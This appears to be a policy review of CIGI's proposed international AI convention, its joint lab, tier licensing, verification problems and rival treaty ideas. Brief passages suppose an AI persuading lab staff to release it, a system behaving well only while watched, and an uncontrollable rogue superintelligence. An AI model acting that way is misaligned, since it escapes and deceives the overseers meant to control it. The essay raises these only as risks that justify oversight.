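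In the other scenario, AI advances rapidly and nobody has a reliable way to control it. Many of the most advanced systems go to the joint lab, and even the lab holds back from training the most powerful models it could. The licensing system has to stop its members from producing dangerous models and keep everyone else from getting the computing power to do so.

Shutting outsiders out would start with licensing compute providers, the companies that supply computing power. The agency would set the licence conditions, and providers would presumably have to check who their customers were and what they were training. If a whole country stayed out, members would probably have to stop selling it advanced chips, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

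Such a blockade gets harder as training a given model takes less computing power. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year (an invented rate), a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028, and many more groups could afford to train it in secret. Anthropic's figures prompted a discussion of this problem on the forum LessWrong, in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. The opening comment called them "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. One reply agreed that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Another answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which could still be a lot. That seems right, so the blockade would delay those capabilities, but nobody can say for how long.

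The year 2026 looks much more like the fast scenario. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a widely used capability index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The feedback loop that the CIGI paper presented as hypothetical has started. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Methods for controlling AI haven't kept up. Kaplan cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks over concerns about self-improvement. A company confident in its control methods would have had little reason to do this.

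Under the most-conservative-estimate rule, some models that companies already sell might well be classified as tier three. Their developers would then have to withdraw them from customers and leave the technology to the joint lab. Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't describe a transition for this case, which was easier to overlook in 2024.

### The joint lab

Cass-Beggs wrote about the lab again a year later with two new co-authors. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) ask why countries might choose to collaborate on such a lab. They compare its advantages and drawbacks with those of an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would develop human-level general AI alone. They also cover the lab's functions, governance, protection against leaks, and plans for responding if AI development creates a global security threat.

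"Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges" proposes running the lab like a Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, the type with the strictest containment, used for pathogens such as Ebola. The comparison suits a lab whose main purpose is containment. It is weaker on theft, because a thief can copy a model's weights over a network without removing the original. It also leaves out the possibility that a very capable AI system might try to persuade staff to release it, which a virus can't do.

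Housing the most dangerous systems in a single lab would leave fewer places to guard, but it would also make the lab a prime target for spies. The lab would advise the council that authorizes its projects, so it would have a say in whether to build bigger models despite having an interest in building them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a blunter approach. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, while keeping current, safe applications available. It would, roughly, place everything dangerous beyond the present frontier in CIGI's tier four.

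### The technical obstacles

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology for their protocol doesn't exist yet. Verifying compliance would require detecting and measuring how people use computing power around the world, and many of the tools for this aren't ready.

Later work has made some progress. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and publish how they divide it between research and serving customers. They judge that companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. A company's logs can't reveal a data centre that nobody knows about, so the proposal would help more with the licensing system's first job than with its second.

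Even a willing company may not let outsiders publish everything they find. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Inspectors under the protocol would face the same difficulty with higher stakes, because a rival government would have to take their word for what they had seen.

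Tests for dangerous capabilities are another weak point. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results substantially, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged its tests can't certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that failing a test is more informative than passing one. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone build a bioweapon, but one that passes may not be able to either, since answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work.

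It is therefore reassuring when a model fails a test, but this is becoming rarer. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests remain that can show what a model cannot do, although companies rely on such limits to justify releasing models. This would raise the CIGI commission's most conservative estimates and move even harmless models into higher tiers.

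CIGI's paper also calls for better ways to protect critical information about advanced models. A single theft could undo much of the tier system, because a thief with the weights can strip out a model's safety features and run it without a licence.

The authors' most basic doubt is whether anyone can obtain strong assurance about an unprecedented technology. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor because they know how pumps and valves fail and have decades of experience. Nobody has a comparable record for a system more capable than its testers, which might behave well only while they are watching. If such assurance is impossible, the conservative rule would keep the most capable systems in tier four indefinitely, and the protocol would become a permanent ban on them.

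## How the proposal was received and what followed

Cass-Beggs and colleagues invited feedback from readers, but little seems to have been published. No government or UN body appears to have taken up the Convention, and few outside researchers seem to have examined it closely. Scholefield and colleagues are the main exception. In their March 2025 review of treaty proposals, they recommend a different treaty and reject the joint lab's special status.

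### The 2025 review and its rival treaty

The reviewers use the CIGI paper mainly as an example and don't assess whether its design would work. They cite its joint lab, its ban on unacceptable risks, its security requirements and its list of nine protocols, and they present it alongside the work of Villalobos and Maas as a second argument for a framework convention.

Their own proposal is a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere. A developer planning a model above a compute threshold would have to let these institutes test the model at intervals during development and give them some access to its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's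 security and safety culture, and cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer used.

| | CIGI's Protocol on AI Safety | The conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight | Assessed risk | Training compute, possibly with other measures |
| Who sets the threshold | A political council | The safety institutes |
| Who assesses the models | A scientific commission | The safety institutes |
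| What happens to models too risky for companies | The joint lab may build some; nobody may build the rest | Development pauses |

Scholefield and colleagues explicitly refuse to exempt an international research institute from a pause, and they list the CIGI paper first among the proposals that include such an exemption. They give no reason, but a plausible one is that an exempt lab could build the system everyone else had agreed was too dangerous. However, a pause with no exempt lab would leave nobody free to study such a system under secure conditions, which is part of the CIGI lab's purpose.

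The conditional treaty would be quicker to set up, because many of the institutes already exist. It would also avoid the fight over votes in a new council, but it would raise a similar problem. An institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so China would have to trust an American verdict on an American model, and vice versa. China had no official safety institute when the review came out, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

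The reviewers' proposal is also unclear about models whose risk nobody can estimate. The reviewers want the institutes to be convinced that a model is safe enough, but then require a pause if the institutes determine that it isn't. The institutes could easily be unconvinced that a model is safe enough without determining that it isn't. CIGI's rule of relying on the most conservative reasonable estimate handles this case better.

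The reviewers consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives for attracting members, but they recommend provisions for neither. The CIGI proposal has the same gap.

### The case against a comprehensive treaty

In 2024, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and separately Huw Roberts and colleagues, raised a broader objection that applies to both designs, arguing that new AI treaties and institutions are infeasible in the near future. As Scholefield and colleagues summarize their case, the great powers are competing for economic and military advantage, the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently, and treaties take very long to negotiate and ratify.

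Both groups would instead strengthen what they call the regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions and agreements with no single treaty above them. For AI, this includes the UN, the G7, the BRICS group of emerging economies, technical standards bodies, the safety institutes and the AI summits. Klein and Patrick expect different states to join different parts. In the short term they foresee declarations, norms and non-binding agreements, which could lead to firmer ones. Roberts and colleagues add that an expert body could lead informally by identifying goals that existing institutions share and helping them exchange information.

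Their shared example is climate change, where treaties coexist with UN agencies, scientific panels, small groups of states and business coalitions. But the climate regime has a framework convention at its centre, so the example shows that the two approaches are compatible, not that the complex would work as well without the convention. The real disagreement is over whether a treaty should come first and give the other efforts a direction, or last, once they have built enough trust.

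Robert Trager and colleagues propose a way to put institutions first and still have some enforcement. An international organization would certify whether each country's AI rules meet common standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This could begin without a treaty, and the trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Nuclear energy is a partial precedent. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and expanded its mandate through the non-proliferation treaty of 1968.

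Another alternative is to make narrow agreements on single problems. The best evidence for this approach comes from Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves, who mention keeping autonomous weapons under human oversight and out of nuclear systems as possible common ground between the United States and China. The two rivals can agree on either of those without a convention, nine protocols or a joint lab. But each agreement covers only its own problem, and negotiators have to start from scratch on the next one.

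The record of treaties in general also gives some support to the sceptics. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues is titled *International Treaties have mostly Failed to Produce their Intended Effects*. According to Scholefield and colleagues, treaties did better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. The CIGI Convention would have neither feature at the start, though its safety protocol would have enforcement if states could agree on it.

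### The CIGI authors' reply

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge most of the obstacles to cooperation. They expect political polarization to weaken support for international agreements and rivalry to make AI development more secretive and more tolerant of risk. They also admit that states have strong incentives to break their promises to gain an advantage. Even so, they think the danger and potential benefits of AI give states "enormous incentives" to cooperate.

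Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether governments believe the most powerful systems can be controlled. A government that thinks it can control them will want everyone else to hold back while it goes ahead, despite a shared interest in safety. If it thinks nobody can control them, it will see no value in winning the race and good reason to hold back. The authors seem to recognize this when they write that success requires a strong shared understanding of the risks. The shared interest is real, but it will do little to restrain the leading governments until they are convinced of the danger, and a treaty alone can't convince them.

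Their other two pieces of evidence are weaker. Surveys show that the public is wary of advanced AI and supports efforts to reduce its risks, but not how much people would sacrifice for safety or whether the issue would change their vote. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which proves that they can agree on a text about AI risk, but that text didn't require either country to give up much.

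By 2026, the sceptics had the stronger case on feasibility. The United States was leaving the climate convention. In Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, members of the House of Lords called for an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that a minister dismissed the idea in January, arguing that Britain would protect itself best by becoming a world leader in building and using AI. This is the competitive logic that Klein, Patrick and Roberts had described.

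But the regime complex hasn't produced global guardrails against loss of control either. In December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* still treated them as something governments had yet to secure. A treaty is unlikely, but that is a weak reason to prefer the regime complex if it leaves the same gap.

### What the Initiative did next

The Global AI Risks Initiative kept working on several parts of the problem. Besides the 2025 joint lab paper, its staff contributed to CIGI's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), which addressed the countries that a universal treaty would most need to join in large numbers. The initiative's closest contact with a government was through the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

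On 26 March 2025, the two organizations brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures that the participants considered, all set in 2030:

- **AI stall.** The technology barely improves, but its spread through the economy still transforms work and security.
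- **Precarious precipice.** AI outperforms people at many computer tasks and may be one breakthrough away from human-level general ability.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligent system.
- **Hyperpower.** A single company or state controls the only one.
- **Rogue superintelligence.** Nobody can control it.

The authors consider the middle assumption, that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, highly unrealistic. They include it because current efforts to build such systems depend on it, and because it lets them ask what would go wrong even if the technical problem were solved.

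Cass-Beggs and da Mota's answer addresses concentration of power, which the 2024 paper reserved for protocol E but did not develop. They recommend checks at three levels: within companies, to stop a chief executive and a few allies from taking control of a system; within countries, to stop a political or military leader from doing so; and between countries. In a footnote, they go much further, writing that even in an established democracy, ordinary checks and balances may fail against a faction that controls both the army and the most powerful AI. The only reliable check, they suggest, might be to place such a system under an international body that includes rival military powers, each able to threaten retaliation if another tried to seize it.

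This is the best argument for a joint lab in either publication, and it has little to do with containing accidents. It also partly answers the worry that a single lab would concentrate power, since no member could use the lab's systems alone. But it depends on the members remaining rivals. If two or three of them made a deal, nobody outside the lab could stop them. The authors acknowledge that an international faction could capture such a body.

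Their position on development hardened too. The 2024 proposal would have sorted systems into tiers by assessed risk. The authors now recommend preventing anyone from developing human-level general AI or superintelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Scientists would define the capability thresholds above which a developer needs authorization, and citizens would help decide how much risk to accept. This is the same division between technical and political judgment as in the safety protocol.

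Some of the workshop's other ideas also resemble the protocol. Participants who discussed the precarious precipice suggested licensing AI development and cross-border verification. There is no sign that they took these ideas from the 2024 paper, which the report cites only in a footnote, as an example of a binding agreement between leading AI powers. Participants also noted that in the hyperpower scenario, the leading country could pretend to destroy its superintelligence under an agreement and carry on in secret. Inspections that begin after the system exists may therefore be too late to verify anything.

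The Privy Council Office helped host the exercise, but this doesn't make the recommendations Canadian policy. The report states that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organizations.

They also chose their recommendations without considering political feasibility. They assume that ideas can move quickly from unthinkable to acceptable, as happened in the financial crisis of 2008, the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Scholefield and colleagues expect something similar, since people may respond only to concrete harm, and they want governments to start collecting reports of AI incidents now. This is a reasonable account of how politics works, but relying on a crisis is dangerous here, because it would have to be serious enough to frighten governments yet small enough to survive. The CIGI authors themselves think it would most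 likely be too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it could outthink humanity.

### Advice to Canada

Cass-Beggs and da Mota address all governments, especially those of the United States and China. If those two countries won't cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want others to build the foundations of an agreement that the AI powers could join later. Cass-Beggs then applied this idea to Canada in a public talk. The talk's notice, Trajectory Labs' *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, describes a coalition of willing middle powers that Canada would help lead. Canada has no direct influence over the companies most likely to build superintelligence, so its main option is to organize other countries in the same position.

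The 2024 paper did not name the members of its core group. The talk puts the middle powers first, which is more realistic about the United States and China but initially leaves out the countries with the leading developers.

The workshop, though not the Convention, has had some influence on Canadian debate. In August 2026, a policy paper from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) cited the workshop in support of preparing for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. The paper also answers the objection that Canada needn't plan for a technology it won't build, and it reports that more than thirty members of parliament and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority.

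CIGI's *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* is compatible with the proposal. It urges Canada to talk to competitors as well as allies about the riskiest military uses of AI, a subject that the 2024 paper assigned to protocol G. Cass-Beggs repeated the general warning at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that the world was least prepared for human-level general AI and superintelligence.

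### The closest official and expert proposals

Several recent initiatives resemble parts of the CIGI design, though they did not necessarily come from it. The broadest is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Canada's AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change* (Wasif, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres presented its launch in September 2025 as a step from principles to practice, and contrasts the optimism in the chamber with the mood in briefing rooms in Washington and Beijing. The Dialogue has the global reach that CIGI wanted for its Convention, but it is a forum for discussion, not a treaty. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members had also promised an independent scientific panel on AI. Like the CIGI commission, the panel would draw on experts from many countries, but it would publish reports and would not decide which models a company may train.

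In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed turning the Dialogue into something firmer through a Global AI Governance Roadmap, which would combine scattered initiatives in one framework instrument with annexes for governments to negotiate. This is the proposal closest in form to the CIGI Convention, though the annexes may be a difference. Unlike a protocol, an annex is normally part of the agreement it belongs to. If the Roadmap followed that practice, governments would find it harder to accept the principles while avoiding the details, and would probably be less willing to join.

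The two proposals also have different priorities. The NYU plan responds to unequal benefits, control over AI infrastructure, and incompatible national rules. The first is one of CIGI's three challenges and the second is close to the subject of protocol E, but the plan isn't aimed at catastrophic risk. Governments that dislike talk of extinction might therefore find it easier to support, though it would leave out the problem CIGI considers too urgent to delay.

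Chatham House recommends that Britain use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek guardrails against loss of control over AI. This aim matches half of CIGI's safety protocol, but the forum is much smaller than a universal treaty. Chatham House stresses that the effort requires the United States and China. Both already belong to the G20, but membership doesn't make them agree, and a British government that has just defended racing ahead would find it awkward to argue for restraint.

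Two other proposals deal with the powers' reluctance in opposite ways. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to halt dangerous AI advances, with the United States and China leading the coalition from the start. They accept that the two countries don't trust each other, so they make verification central to the design. If the agreement worked, it would cover the systems that matter most, but it first needs the signatures of the two countries that are hardest to persuade.

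*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, posted on LessWrong, follows the route that Cass-Beggs now recommends to Canada. It adds a rule that CIGI's core group lacks: the agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Trade restrictions and the group's growing size would then put pressure on other countries. By rough current figures, the European Union and India could meet both conditions alone. Such a coalition could start without American or Chinese permission, but few of the companies it was trying to restrain would be in its territory. Its success would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the threat of losing access to its markets was enough to change American and Chinese policy.
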